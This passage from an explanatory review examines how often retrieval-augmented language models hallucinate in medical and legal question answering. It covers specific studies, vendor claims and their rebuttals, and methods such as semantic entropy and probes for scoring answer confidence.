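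The researchers removed all citations to hide which answers used retrieval, but the surgeons still guessed correctly 98.5% of the time, so their expectations could have affected their marks. The judge's agreement with them therefore does not prove that the judge was neutral. The best reason to believe in a large reduction is that it appeared in all five models and again on new questions. The hallucination rate, as scored by the judge, fell from 32% to 1% on 25 further questions about the same guideline and from 40% to 4% on 20 questions about a second guideline.

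### When the documents do not cover the question

The researchers wrote all of those questions from the guideline, so it contained the answers, but patients may ask about things a guideline doesn't cover. In *Exploring Patient Perspectives, Engagement, and Output Quality*, Donner, Knauer and colleagues (2025) tested ChatGPT in real consultations before hip replacement surgery at the Charité hospital in Berlin. A doctor typed in each patient's questions and read the answers aloud. Twelve patients asked ordinary ChatGPT 39 questions. Another twelve asked 52 questions of a version that could draw on the hospital's own document about the operation and the care around it.

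Physicians found false or misleading statements in 15 of the 39 answers without retrieval (38%) and 5 of the 52 answers with retrieval (10%). The two groups of patients asked different questions, and the researchers filled the groups in order instead of assigning patients at random. The answers with retrieval were also about a third as long. Retrieval may therefore not explain all of the difference, although the result is in line with the larger studies.

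In four of the five errors with retrieval, ChatGPT answered a question that the hospital's document did not cover, although the prompt told it to use only the document. Joren and colleagues measured the same failure in models given insufficient context. The physicians rated two of the five errors as alarming, their most serious grade, compared with one of the 15 without retrieval. There are too few errors to show that retrieval makes the remaining ones worse, but they show that a lower error rate need not mean milder errors. The patients heard each false answer before the doctor corrected it at the end of the session.

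A larger collection does not guarantee better coverage. In *Multi-step retrieval and reasoning improves radiology question answering with large language models*, Wind, Sopa and colleagues (2025) built a system that searches Radiopaedia, a reference site for radiologists, separately for each possible diagnosis and compiles the results into a report. They tested it with 25 models on 104 multiple-choice questions. A radiologist judged the retrieved material relevant for only 48 of the questions (46%). A report failed if it contained any incorrect or off-topic content, so some of the other 56 probably contained something useful.

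Average accuracy rose from 67% without retrieval to 75% with it. Most of the gain came from the 48 questions with relevant material, fewer than half of the total, where accuracy rose from 68% to 81%. This implies a gain of only about 3 or 4 points on the rest.

Wind and colleagues define a hallucination as a wrong answer given even though a radiologist judged the retrieved material relevant, and report an average rate of about 9%. That is a percentage of all 104 questions, but only 48 had relevant material. The models got about 20% of those 48 wrong, and about 30% of the other 56. GPT-5 got 3 of the 48 and 9 of the 56 wrong, so three quarters of its errors were on questions without relevant material. It still answered 47 of those 56 correctly, presumably from memory or by reasoning.

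Retrieving irrelevant material can also make a model's answers worse. In *When Retrieval Hurts*, Idoko, Olabisi and colleagues (2026) had a model write reports on 100 chest X-rays and scored the findings from 0 to 1, with deductions for both missed and false ones. The model scored 0.20 from the images alone, 0.40 with reports on similar earlier X-rays, and 0.04 with mismatched reports.

The reason was that the model copied from the retrieved text. Even with relevant retrieval, 95% of its reports contained a run of eight words that appeared in the retrieved text but not in the correct report. A finding copied this way may be true of the earlier X-ray but not the current one. The model, LLaVA-1.5, dates from 2023, and current models may copy less. But any system that retrieves similar cases has to keep the facts of those cases separate from the patient's.

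### A test in which retrieval did not help

Retrieval can fail to improve accuracy even when the collection contains the right guideline. Rewthamrongsris, Thongchotchat and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Retrieval-Augmented Generation-Large Language Models for Infective Endocarditis Prophylaxis*, asked models 28 true-or-false questions about when dental patients need antibiotics to prevent a dangerous heart infection. The models retrieved text from the American Heart Association's 2021 guideline. The researchers could compare three models' results with an earlier test without retrieval. GPT-4o scored 78.6% both times, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro did worse with the guideline.

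Neither fall was statistically significant. Each test had 28 questions, so one question was worth 3.6 percentage points, and the two tests took place at different times. When the prompt began "You are an experienced dentist", Gemini did slightly better with retrieval than without, and only Claude still did worse. The results are therefore weak evidence that retrieval lowered scores, but they do not show the large gains found in the German study.

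Rewthamrongsris and colleagues offer two explanations. Large models may have already learned a well-known guideline in training, so the retrieved passages add little and can make answers worse. The guideline also puts much of its key information, such as which drug to give and which patients need it, in tables. Their system converted the document to plain text and split it into pieces of about 1,000 characters, which can separate a dose from its row heading.

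The scoring may also have contributed, because it counted refusals and expressions of uncertainty as wrong. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 42.1% with retrieval, below the 50% expected from random guessing. Refusals could explain this, in which case the model gave false advice less often than its score implies.

Accuracy also counts all errors equally. Mourão and Juliasse (2026) point out in the letter *Re: Evaluating RAG-LLMs for Infective Endocarditis Prophylaxis* that withholding antibiotics from a patient with an artificial heart valve can do much more harm than giving them to someone at low risk. Two models with the same score could therefore differ greatly in safety if one's errors are mostly undertreatment and the other's are mostly overtreatment.

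### How a conversation misdirects the search

In all of these studies except the one in Berlin, the model received each question on its own. Doctors and patients tend to ask several questions in a row, and a system may use the earlier ones when it searches for information to answer the next. Jung, Cho and colleagues (2026) tested how this affects the answers in *RAG in clinical practice*.

One retrieval system split a 2024 European guideline on chronic coronary disease into overlapping pieces of 1,000 characters, retrieved the best five for each question and passed them to GPT-5 mini. In the test, an imagined patient who had had coronary bypass surgery after a heart attack asked which anti-clotting drug such patients should take for life, how strongly the guideline recommends it, and when they might temporarily take a second drug.

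The researchers ran this question 100 times with no earlier conversation, then 100 times each after 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 earlier questions and answers on related topics. A second model, GPT-5, judged whether the retrieved passages supported each answer. It marked 5 of the 100 answers as hallucinations when there was no earlier conversation, and 40 of 100 after ten exchanges. With longer histories, the rate stayed between 37% and 44%.

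Including the conversation in a search is useful because a follow-up such as "And for how long?" contains almost nothing to search for. But the retriever compares passages with a single vector, and if earlier exchanges influence that vector, it represents the conversation as well as the question.

In an invented example, each vector has only two numbers, one for bypass surgery and one for stents (small tubes that hold an artery open). The vector for the user's question alone is (0.9, 0.3). A passage on bypass surgery has the vector (0.9, 0.2), and a passage on stents has (0.3, 0.9). The inner products with the question are 0.87 for the bypass passage and 0.54 for the stent passage, so the retriever ranks the bypass passage first. If earlier questions, mostly about stents, move the search vector to (0.4, 0.8), the products become 0.52 and 0.84, and the retriever ranks the stent passage first,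 although the user's question has not changed.

Jung and colleagues give a similar example. With no conversation history, the system retrieved the sentence recommending lifelong aspirin after bypass surgery. After ten exchanges, it retrieved a passage about patients who had received stents and also needed a different kind of blood thinner. That passage was authoritative and up to date, but it concerned a different procedure and group of patients.

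Jung and colleagues propose three safeguards but did not test them. The main one is to have the retriever search using only the latest question, without the earlier conversation. This would have had no drawback in their study, because the question was complete in itself. But the system would first have to rewrite a follow-up like "And for how long?" as a full question, and a bad rewrite could misdirect the search again. The second safeguard is an automatic check of each answer against the source documents. The third is to compare key facts, such as doses and strengths of recommendation, with a structured database, much as Liu and colleagues looked up leaflets by drug code.

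### What the rise from 5% to 40% measures

Chance does not explain the rise. If the 100 runs are independent, 5 in 100 is compatible with a true rate of about 2% to 11%, and 40 in 100 with about 31% to 50%. However, repeating one question 100 times shows only how consistently the system answers it after this conversation, so these ranges do not apply to other questions or conversations. The longer histories are not independent tests either, because they all came from the same simulated dialogue. They might have affected the search less for a question with more distinctive wording, and more for another.

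The judge also measured support, not truth, so the same true sentence could count as a hallucination once the retrieved passages changed.

In the published example, the answer still recommended lifelong aspirin after ten exchanges, and the judge accepted that part. The judge objected to the answer's strengths of recommendation for taking two drugs because the passages did not explicitly state them. Jung and colleagues say the answer contained an incorrect class of recommendation, but the judge's reason shows only that the class was missing from the passages. If the guideline gives that class on another page, the answer was correct but unsupported by the passages.

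The conversation history affected the search, but the model also received it when writing its answer, so some of the unsupported details could have come from the history itself. Keeping the retrieved passages fixed while lengthening the conversation would have separated the two effects. The experiment gives good reason to believe that support for a system's answers can collapse during a conversation, but it does not show how often such a system tells a doctor something false.

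An audit of another system found that its automated checker often disagreed with human experts. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026) had GPT-5.4 answer 160 cardiology questions from memory. A smaller model, GPT-4.1 mini, then checked each claim against passages from four European guidelines, and the system rewrote the claims that failed. The researchers reviewed all 606 claims that the checker had rejected on its first pass and found that 284 were hallucinations, 235 had been rejected wrongly, and 87 followed a different source or another version of the guideline.

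The audit does not justify halving the 40%, because Jung and colleagues used a stronger judge and asked it a different question. But the audit does show that someone has to check a judge's verdicts by hand before treating its counts as counts of false answers.

The audit also provides evidence on the second safeguard. Automatic checking and rewriting reduced hallucinated content roughly tenfold. But a single run caught only 36–41% of the real hallucinations that the researchers identified, while three runs together caught 71–80%. The corrections had introduced 35% of the genuine errors left in the final answers. A physician also did a separate blind review of 100 claims that the system had accepted, which gave an estimated share of missed errors of 3.2%, with a plausible range of 0.7% to 6.7%.

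### Errors in a working hospital

The Berlin consultations involved only 24 patients who used ChatGPT, while Singapore General Hospital has tested PEACH, a chatbot for doctors, on more cases. PEACH uses Claude 3.5 Sonnet with 35 of the hospital's own protocols for preparing patients for surgery. *Real-world Deployment and Evaluation of PErioperative AI CHatbot (PEACH)* (2024) reports a silent test on real cases. Clinicians made their own decisions first, according to *AI is already in the theatre of war*, an article on medical chatbots in conflict zones. Evaluators compared the chatbot's output with guidelines and expert opinion afterwards, so a wrong answer could not affect a patient's care.

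Of PEACH's 240 answers, 232 (96.7%) were correct. After seeing these results, the team amended one of the protocols, and the figure rose to 235 (97.9%). The evaluators counted one hallucination and two deviations from the protocols. These rates are much lower than those in Berlin, but answering doctors' questions about local protocols is a narrower task than answering whatever patients ask. The 240 answers also came from 80 cases, each run three times, so they provide less independent evidence than 240 separate cases would.

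The clinic sees about 25,000 patients a year, according to Singapore General Hospital. If doctors asked PEACH for one recommendation per patient, an error rate of 2.1% would produce about 520 wrong recommendations. The study's margin of error, 0.9% to 4.8%, would put the number between about 225 and 1,200. How many would matter depends on the kind of error and whether the doctor noticed it.

Doctors at the clinic began using the PEACH chatbot in December 2024, as The Straits Times reported in *AI chatbot to help SGH save money, time with pre-surgery assessments* (2025). In a later randomised trial of 272 consultations by 14 physicians, Ke, Yang Ong and colleagues (2025) found no significant overall reduction in the time doctors spent on documentation. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*, a review of such tools, notes that in 26 consultations the doctor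 was meant to use PEACH but did not, and that the analysis moved these cases to the comparison group. This weakens the comparison, because doctors may have skipped the chatbot for particular kinds of patients. The trial looked at documentation, user acceptance and cost, so it adds little evidence about how often the advice is wrong once doctors can act on it.

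## Commercial legal research tools put to the test

PEACH's developers chose the chatbot's documents and could amend a protocol after seeing its answers. Law firms rarely have that control. They buy research tools ready-made, and the vendors disclose little about how the tools search, which model they use or how often they make errors.

LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, the owner of Westlaw, have long dominated legal research in the United States. In late 2023 and early 2024, each released tools that search its own legal database and write answers with citations. LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". Casetext, which Thomson Reuters had bought, told customers that its assistant "does not make up facts". A Thomson Reuters executive said that retrieval "dramatically reduces hallucinations to nearly zero". None of these companies had published evidence for the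 claims, according to Magesh and colleagues, a team from Stanford and Yale that ran the first systematic test of such tools.

### 202 questions, marked by hand

The researchers assembled 202 questions in four groups. Eighty were general research questions, such as bar exam problems or requests to define a doctrine. Seventy had answers that depended on place or date, such as whether employers in the Sixth Circuit, the territory of one federal appeals court, must accommodate a disability that makes commuting difficult. Another 22 had a false premise, such as a request for a case holding that pedestrians commit theft if they absorb sunlight that would otherwise reach someone's solar panels. The last 30 asked for simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion.

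The researchers registered the questions publicly in March 2024, before running the test, so they could not later pick the ones that made the tools look worst. They then pasted each question by hand into Lexis+ AI, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI. The last is a Thomson Reuters tool that searches only guides and articles by the company's lawyers, not cases or statutes.

For comparison, GPT-4 answered the same questions without retrieval. Its prompt instructed it to cite cases and not to hedge unless absolutely necessary. The instruction not to hedge discourages abstention, so it probably raised GPT-4's hallucination rate and made the retrieval tools look better.

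The markers counted an answer of any length as incorrect if it contained a false statement, even one irrelevant to the question. If an answer was correct, they checked its citations. An *accurate* answer was correct and cited valid support. A *hallucinated* answer was either incorrect or misgrounded, meaning that it cited a source that did not support its claim. An *incomplete* answer was a refusal, an irrelevant reply, or a correct answer without citations for its key claims. A correct answer that addressed only part of the question could still count as accurate.

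To test whether others would apply these definitions the same way, a fourth marker, working only from the written instructions, marked 48 of the answers again. The new marks matched the original ones in 85.4% of cases. Some of that agreement would occur by chance, so the researchers also report Cohen's kappa,

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa is 0 when markers agree no more often than chance would produce, and 1 when they always agree. Here it was 0.77, which implies a chance agreement of about 37%. That is good for such a complex task, but the markers still disagreed on about one answer in seven, so a gap of a few points between two tools means little.

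### How the ranking depends on refusals

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, leaving out incomplete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% | 46% |
| GPT-4 without retrieval | 49% | 8% | 43% | 47% |

Ask Practical Law AI ties with Lexis+ AI for the lowest hallucination rate over all questions, but it gave only 74 complete answers, and 34 of those were hallucinations. The last column, calculated from the published counts, shows hallucinations as a share of complete answers, and here Ask Practical Law AI is level with GPT-4. This measure is close to selective risk and is the relevant one for a lawyer who already has a complete answer on the screen. Only Lexis+ AI did clearly better on it than GPT-4. The differences among the other three are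 small enough to be chance.

The counts of hallucinated answers by type of question show where retrieval helped:

| Type of question | Questions | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw | Practical Law | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General research | 80 | 16 | 27 | 11 | 34 |
| Place or date | 70 | 13 | 29 | 18 | 34 |
| False premise | 22 | 4 | 5 | 1 | 2 |
| Simple facts | 30 | 1 | 5 | 4 | 17 |

Retrieval reduced wrong answers most on questions about simple facts, where a model without documents makes up facts it didn't learn in training. But incomplete answers replaced many of the wrong ones. Lexis+ AI answered 15 of the 30 simple-fact questions accurately, compared with 9 for GPT-4, and gave incomplete answers to 14. Retrieval made much less difference to Westlaw's results on questions about place or date, which account for much of the research lawyers need.

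Westlaw's tool, which appears to run on GPT-4, did worse than GPT-4 alone on some questions. Twenty of the general questions asked for a well-established rule, such as the four factors that decide whether copying is "fair use". GPT-4 hallucinated on one of these, Westlaw's tool on nine and Lexis+ AI on none. Twenty questions are too few for a firm conclusion, but the result resembles that of the dental guideline test, in which retrieval did not help models that may already have known the guideline.

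Westlaw's answers were also the longest, averaging 350 words against 219 for Lexis+ AI and 175 for Practical Law. If every word carried the same independent risk of error, lengthening Lexis+ AI's answers to 350 words would raise its rate in the last column from 21% to about 31%. Westlaw's rate was 44%, so by this rough calculation length would explain a little under half of the gap.

### An invented judge and an overruled case

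When the researchers asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by Luther A. Wilgarten, a fictional judge, it returned *Luther v. Locke*, a real 2010 decision from a federal court in Virginia. Judge Leonie Brinkema wrote that decision, and it was hardly notable, since only one later case outside the same dispute had cited it.

The error probably began in the search. The plaintiff's name was William Luther, and the order, about 900 words long, used "judge" nine times, so its text resembled a question about a Judge Luther. The model then wrote as if the document answered the question. It described the case as an appeal from a decision by a Judge Ellis, which should have raised doubts about Wilgarten's role. A lawyer who clicked the citation would have found a real case.

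The researchers included two questions about Wilgarten in the test, and only Lexis+ AI hallucinated on them. GPT-4 and Westlaw's tool handled both correctly, and Practical Law's tool gave incomplete responses to both.

The abortion answer described earlier, which relied on the overruled *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, went wrong at a later step. Lexis+ AI cited a valid case, *Planned Parenthood v. Reynolds*. LexisNexis checks citations with Shepard's, a service that tracks how later courts have treated each case, and Shepard's correctly gave *Reynolds* a positive symbol. But that symbol did not cover *Casey*, which the passage from *Reynolds* relied on for the legal standard in the answer. To catch the error, the system would have had to check both cases.

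The researchers found this answer during a trial run, so it does not count towards Lexis+ AI's 17%. Ask Practical Law AI made the same mistake in the scored test. It cited three articles for the "undue burden" standard, but all three discussed the reversal, and one had "Overturning of Roe v. Wade" in its title.

Magesh and colleagues repeatedly found statements in Westlaw's answers that were based on overruled cases but had no citation. They suspect that the system writes the answer first, then adds citations and leaves out any case flagged as overruled. If so, flagging leaves readers without citations for the statements most likely to be false.

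### Why law is hard to search

The law on a question is usually spread over many decisions written across decades, whereas a hospital protocol is a single document that someone keeps up to date. Legal databases keep old decisions because lawyers still need them. Several decisions may use nearly the same words, although only one governs the case at hand.

Most obviously, a legal rule may hold in one state but not in the next, or may have changed last month. The rank of the court matters too. In one error, Westlaw presented a ruling by a panel of Ninth Circuit judges as that court's position, although a larger group of the court's judges had overruled the panel in the same case. Another answer said the Nebraska Supreme Court had reversed the US Supreme Court on federal law, which no state court can do.

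A decision also contains much that is not law. Judges recount the facts, set out each side's arguments and quote rules that they go on to reject. Only the *holding*, the court's ruling on the point it had to decide, binds later courts. Two tools retrieved documents on the right subject but misstated the law. Asked about virtual property, Westlaw's tool wrote that a court had recognised players' intellectual property rights in the online game Second Life, but the cited passage only reported that the game's owner had announced it would recognise them. Lexis+ AI described a Missouri ban on sleeping on state land as if it were in force, and cited the decision that struck it down.

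Sometimes someone has to work out the legal issue before a search can start. One bar exam question asked whether a court should grant an airline's motion to dismiss a lawsuit over a fatal plane crash. The issue was negligence, but Practical Law's tool retrieved material on motions to dismiss in bankruptcy and patent cases because the question mentioned a motion to dismiss.

A rule can also be real, current and from the right court, and still not apply. Taranukhin and Shwartz (2026), in *Position*, give the example of someone who has lost a federal case against the Department of Veterans Affairs and asks whether they have 30 days to appeal. The general rule for civil appeals gives 30 days, but a separate provision gives 60 when a federal agency is a party. An answer that cites the general rule would pass a check that the source exists, is on topic and contains the number 30. Taranukhin and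 Shwartz propose checking the jurisdiction, date and legal status of the source for each important claim, and whether the source supports the claim. They would separately score whether the system should have asked for more facts or declined to answer. Their pilot used 18 answers that they wrote themselves, so it shows how to apply these labels but doesn't measure the error rate of real products.

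Better search would help some tools more than others. Lexis+ AI and the two Thomson Reuters tools list the documents they retrieve, so Magesh and colleagues could compare each hallucinated answer with its sources and judge what went wrong.

| Contributing cause | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw | Practical Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search missed the relevant sources | 47% | 20% | 34% |
| Source did not apply (wrong court, place or date, or overruled) | 38% | 23% | 34% |
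| Error in reading or reasoning | 28% | 61% | 49% |
| Agreement with a user's false premise | 6% | 0% | 3% |

The percentages add up to more than 100 for some tools because a wrong answer can have several causes. Some of the attributions are guesses, since the vendors don't reveal which parts of a document the model received. Even so, the causes differed greatly between tools. Lexis+ AI's errors came mostly from failing to find the right authority, while Westlaw's tool often had relevant documents but misread them. Filtering by court and date would do little to prevent misreading, and it is difficult to tell a holding from the rest of an opinion even when the model has the right case.

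### The vendors' objections

The study's first version, in May 2024, covered Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI but not Westlaw's tool. Thomson Reuters objected that the researchers had used Practical Law for a task it was not built for. *Stanford Will Augment Its Study Finding That AI Legal Research Tools Hallucinate* (2024), an article on the legal technology blog LawSites, added that the "nearly zero" quotation had been about Westlaw's tool. Daniel Ho, one of the researchers, replied that they had asked for access to that tool three times without success.

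Thomson Reuters then granted access, and the team added the results at the end of May. The objection to the product had been fair, but the results for the right product did not support the claim. LawSites' *In Redo of Its Study, Stanford Finds Westlaw’s AI Hallucinates* (2024) reported that Westlaw's tool hallucinated at nearly twice the rate of Lexis+ AI.

Mike Dahn, the Westlaw executive who had made the "nearly zero" remark, responded in a post for Thomson Reuters. He wrote that the company's internal tests, in which two lawyers graded each answer, had found about 90% accuracy on the questions customers actually ask. He suggested that the study included types of questions the company rarely or never sees.

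Magesh and colleagues accept that their questions don't represent everyday use. They chose difficult ones to test whether retrieval had solved the problem, and only the vendors know what customers ask. But the published counts suggest that the oddest questions don't explain Westlaw's high hallucination rate. The rate is 37% on the 150 questions left after excluding false premises and simple facts, compared with 33% overall. The internal test may also have used a more lenient definition of accuracy. Dahn's post gives neither the questions nor the marking rules, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of the difference comes from the choice of questions and how much from the marking.

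LexisNexis objected mainly to the definition. Its chief product officer, Jeff Pfeifer, told Artificial Lawyer (*Stanford GenAI Study Debacle*, 2024) that the company's own analysis suggested a much lower hallucination rate. He said "linked" means that a user can click the citation and read the source, and that a citation without a link is one the company could not validate. The guarantee therefore covers whether the cited document exists. *Luther v. Locke* meets that guarantee, and Magesh and colleagues point out that a tool that linked to *Brown v. Board of Education* in every answer would meet it too.

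Dahn's remark was similarly narrow in context. He went on to say that the company did not often see a made-up case name or statute. Retrieval may well have made such inventions rare, but the study's headline rates can't confirm or refute this because they also count misread and inapplicable sources. The rates do show that a lawyer learns little from Dahn's claim, since most of the errors described above involve real documents.

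Pfeifer also said that LexisNexis had released an improved version of Lexis+ AI in late April 2024, after the team tested the tool. Magesh and colleagues agree that their results do not cover the new version. LexisNexis nevertheless promoted the first version of the study as a win over its competitor in *Stanford Study Finds Lexis+ AI Provides Accurate Responses*.

### The 2025 test by Vals AI

*VLAIR* (2025), a more recent comparison by the benchmarking company Vals AI, used 200 research questions typical of private practice. Law firms contributed the questions and reference answers. Three specialised legal products (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage) and ChatGPT answered the questions in July 2025, as did a group of lawyers who could use any research tool except generative AI. Lawyers and law librarians then marked the answers without knowing who or what had written them.

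LawSites reports that the four AI products scored between 78% and 81% for accuracy, and the lawyers scored 71%. ChatGPT, which could search the web, matched the specialised products on accuracy but scored lower on the quality of its sources, with 70% against their average of 76%.

The 80% accuracy figure is an average of marks from 0 to 3, so it does not imply a 20% error rate that can be compared with the 17% and 33% from 2024. An answer with small mistakes that still reached the right conclusion got 2, and only a substantively wrong or missing answer got 0. LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research*, a review for lawyers, nevertheless treats the 80% as meaning that roughly one answer in five contains errors.

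Two products can both score 80% on 100 questions while making different errors. One might get full marks on 80 questions and zero on the other 20, where its answers were wrong or missing. The other might get full marks on 40 and two marks out of three on 60, so that none of its answers scores zero but as many as 60 contain some mistake or omission. Magesh and colleagues would count every answer with a false statement as a hallucination, but would not penalise an omission. They would also count a correct answer as a hallucination if its citation did not support it, whereas Vals AI marked down such citations on a separate scale for sources.

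The same scoring affects the lawyers' 71%. They received fewer zeros than the AI products and lost marks mostly because their shorter answers left out parts of the model answer. The result is evidence that AI products write more complete answers than lawyers working without them, but it does not establish that the products are wrong less often.

Each question also told the product which jurisdiction's law to consult, which removed part of the difficulty of legal search. Scores averaged 14 points lower on the 14 questions that involved more than one jurisdiction. Context also caused trouble. One question asked about a "sponsor" who sells through an unlicensed broker in California. The lawyers recognised it as a securities question and got full marks, while AI products misread it as a real estate question or missed the right provisions, and scored between 3% and 80%.

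The biggest gap in the test is the absence of three large vendors. Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis did not opt in, and vLex agreed to take part but withdrew before publication, as the rules allowed. A vendor that expects a poor result has good reason to stay out or withdraw, so the published scores may be better than those of the market as a whole. They also don't show whether Westlaw or Lexis had improved since 2024.

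### Evidence on current products

According to LLRX's *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?*, LexisNexis released a new assistant, Protégé, in January 2025, and Thomson Reuters released a new CoCounsel in August 2025. The rates from 2024 therefore describe products that lawyers may no longer be using, with models several generations old.

Much of the newer evidence comes from a vendor. Thomson Reuters (2026) describes CoCoBench, a benchmark of several hundred tasks written by attorneys, some of them complete workflows. In *When Legal AI Is Evaluated Like Legal Work, the Results Change*, Alexander (2026) reports on experienced attorneys' review of CoCounsel's work on 50 of the harder tasks. Complete workflows are closer to legal practice than isolated questions, so the benchmark addresses part of Dahn's complaint about unrealistic tests. But Alexander is the Thomson Reuters vice-president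 responsible for CoCounsel's reliability, and the company built the benchmark for its own product. Magesh and colleagues warn that vendor-run audits of facial recognition and hiring software failed to identify serious accuracy problems.

Firms that try to measure reliability themselves face a lot of work. Stanford HAI's *AI on Trial* reports that Paul Weiss, one of the largest American law firms, tested a legal AI product for nearly a year and a half without developing hard metrics, because checking the output took so much effort that any efficiency gain was hard to measure.

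Errors from the newer tools still reach the courts. beSpacific's *“Hallucinations” by West and Lexis AI?* (2026) reports that in April 2026 a federal appeals court found errors in a brief that a lawyer had prepared with CoCounsel. The lawyer apparently prepared it after the August 2025 release. One brief cannot show how often this happens, and without an independent test of the current products, a firm deciding whether to buy one has no reliable error rate to use.

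## How confidence scores are computed and what they miss

Most errors that remain after retrieval look like correct answers, and a confidence score has to distinguish the two before anyone checks them. Developers compute these scores mainly from the model's token probabilities, its own assessment of the answer, agreement among repeated answers, or a separately trained predictor.

### Token probabilities

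The cheapest common score is the average probability of the tokens in the answer,

$$c = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} p_t$$

where *T* is the number of tokens in the answer and *p<sub>t</sub>* is the probability of the *t*-th one. This takes no extra computation, although some commercial providers don't reveal the probabilities. The numbers are easiest to interpret when the model picks from a fixed list, since each option then has a single probability.

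In free text, the average token probability can hide a low probability on the one token that matters. Suppose a ten-token sentence gives the year of a court decision. If the model gives the year a probability of 0.3 and the other nine tokens 0.99 each, the average is 0.92. A model may also spread its probability over several phrasings of the same fact, so that each one scores low.

The average is still informative. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CalibraRL*, computed it for answers that Llama 3 8B, a small open model, gave to factual questions using retrieved passages. Accuracy generally rose with the score, but many wrong answers scored above 0.8. Kamthan (2026), in *AB-RAG*, combined a score for the model's certainty with two measures of the retrieved evidence, and found that only the certainty score was strongly predictive. On one set of short questions, 57.6% of the high-confidence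 answers matched the reference, compared with none of the low-confidence ones. Releasing only the high-confidence answers would have removed many errors, but over 40% of the released answers would still not have matched.

### Asking the model

A system can also prompt the model to give its confidence, from 0% to 100%, along with the answer. This uses only a few extra tokens and works with any chatbot, but the model generates the number in the same way as the rest of its text.

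In *NOVA*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested the stated confidence of four open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, which answered questions using retrieved Wikipedia passages. The average gap between stated confidence and accuracy was more than 40 percentage points for every model.

A second method, called P(True), avoids asking for a number. The system shows the model the question with a proposed answer and asks whether the answer is true or false. It then compares the raw scores, called logits, that the model gives to "True" and "False" as the next token:

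$$P(\text{True}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\ell_{\text{True}} - \ell_{\text{False}})}}$$

Logits of 2.0 and 0.5, for example, give a confidence score of 0.82. Computing the score takes one more short run of the model per answer and requires access to the logits. A model that has learned a falsehood may accept it when checking its own answer.

### Agreement among repeated answers

If a model gives a different answer each time it is asked the same question, at least some of those answers are wrong. A system can therefore estimate confidence by asking a question several times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens, and measuring how closely the answers agree. This method does not require the model's probabilities, so Kamthan used it when a provider hid them.

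Answers can differ in wording and still agree in meaning. *Semantic entropy*, which Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues set out in *Nature* in 2024, deals with this by grouping the answers first. A language model compares pairs of answers, and two belong to the same group if each implies the other. The system then calculates

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

where *p<sub>i</sub>* is the share of answers in group *i*. A higher value means less agreement.

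Suppose a system asks a model for the capital of Australia ten times. Seven answers mean Canberra, two mean Sydney and one means Melbourne. The three groups add 0.25, 0.32 and 0.23 to the entropy, for a total of 0.80 nats, the unit used when the formula takes natural logarithms. Ten answers with different meanings would give 2.30 nats, and ten that all mean Canberra would give 0, even if the model worded each one differently.

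Ten answers of "Sydney" would also give an entropy of 0, and the system would release the error with its highest possible confidence. Semantic entropy measures whether an answer is stable, so it finds errors that change from one attempt to the next, which Farquhar and colleagues called confabulations. For example, DeepSeek gave three different birthdays for Adam Kalai, which is an entropy of 1.10 nats. The method misses errors that a model repeats. A model whose training data ended before 2022 might describe *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which was overruled that year, as current law in every attempt.

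The method also takes a lot of computation. Generating ten answers takes about ten times as much as generating one, and there may be up to 45 pairs to compare.

### Training a separate predictor

The fourth source is a predictor trained on the model's past answers. Developers run the model on questions with known answers, mark each response right or wrong, and train the predictor on the results. One common type, a *probe*, is a logistic regression on the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes as it processes the question. Once trained, a probe adds almost no computation, but it requires labelled questions and access to the activations, which commercial providers seldom give. Without that access, developers can train a second model on the text of the questions and answers.

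Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, compared semantic entropy with a probe on four small open models. Their main measure of ranking was AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a better score than a randomly chosen wrong one. A coin toss would achieve 0.5 and a perfect score 1. These are the results on TriviaQA, a set of general knowledge questions:

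| Model | Semantic entropy | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.884 | 0.813 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.844 | 0.888 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.752 | 0.752 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.823 | 0.750 |

Semantic entropy is still competitive with the probe, but neither method is best for every model. With Qwen, entropy was close to zero for a large share of the questions, some answered correctly and others wrongly. The probe's scores varied within this group, and many of the wrong answers scored as riskier.

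When many answers share the lowest possible entropy, the errors among them limit how low a threshold can push the error rate. Suppose, with invented figures, that 300 of 1,000 answers have an entropy of exactly zero, and that 45 of those 300 are wrong. Even the strictest threshold has to release all 300 or none, so the error rate can't fall below 15% unless the system stops answering. Phillips and colleagues found a similar limit when Ministral answered biomedical questions. The entropy-based scores could not bring the error rate down to 15% or less without withholding nearly all the answers. When the researchers set a threshold to meet a strict target, the error rate on new questions was well above that target.

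Combining entropy with the probe lowered this floor and usually worked better than either score alone. The clearest exception was a set of open-ended medical questions, the hardest in the study, where adding the probe to semantic entropy did not reliably help meet the error targets. All the tests used short answers and models of at most 8 billion parameters, so larger models may make consistent errors more or less often.

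### Why a calibrated score may not help

A confidence score needs both good *calibration* and good *ranking*. Calibration means that scores match how often answers are correct, so answers with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. Ranking means that correct answers score higher than wrong ones. A score can be good on either measure and fail completely on the other.

Take a model that gets 800 of 1,000 questions right, and two invented scores for its answers:

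| | Score A | Score B |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence in each of the 800 correct answers | 80% | 99% |
| Confidence in each of the 200 wrong answers | 80% | 95% |
| Expected calibration error | 0 | 0.18 |
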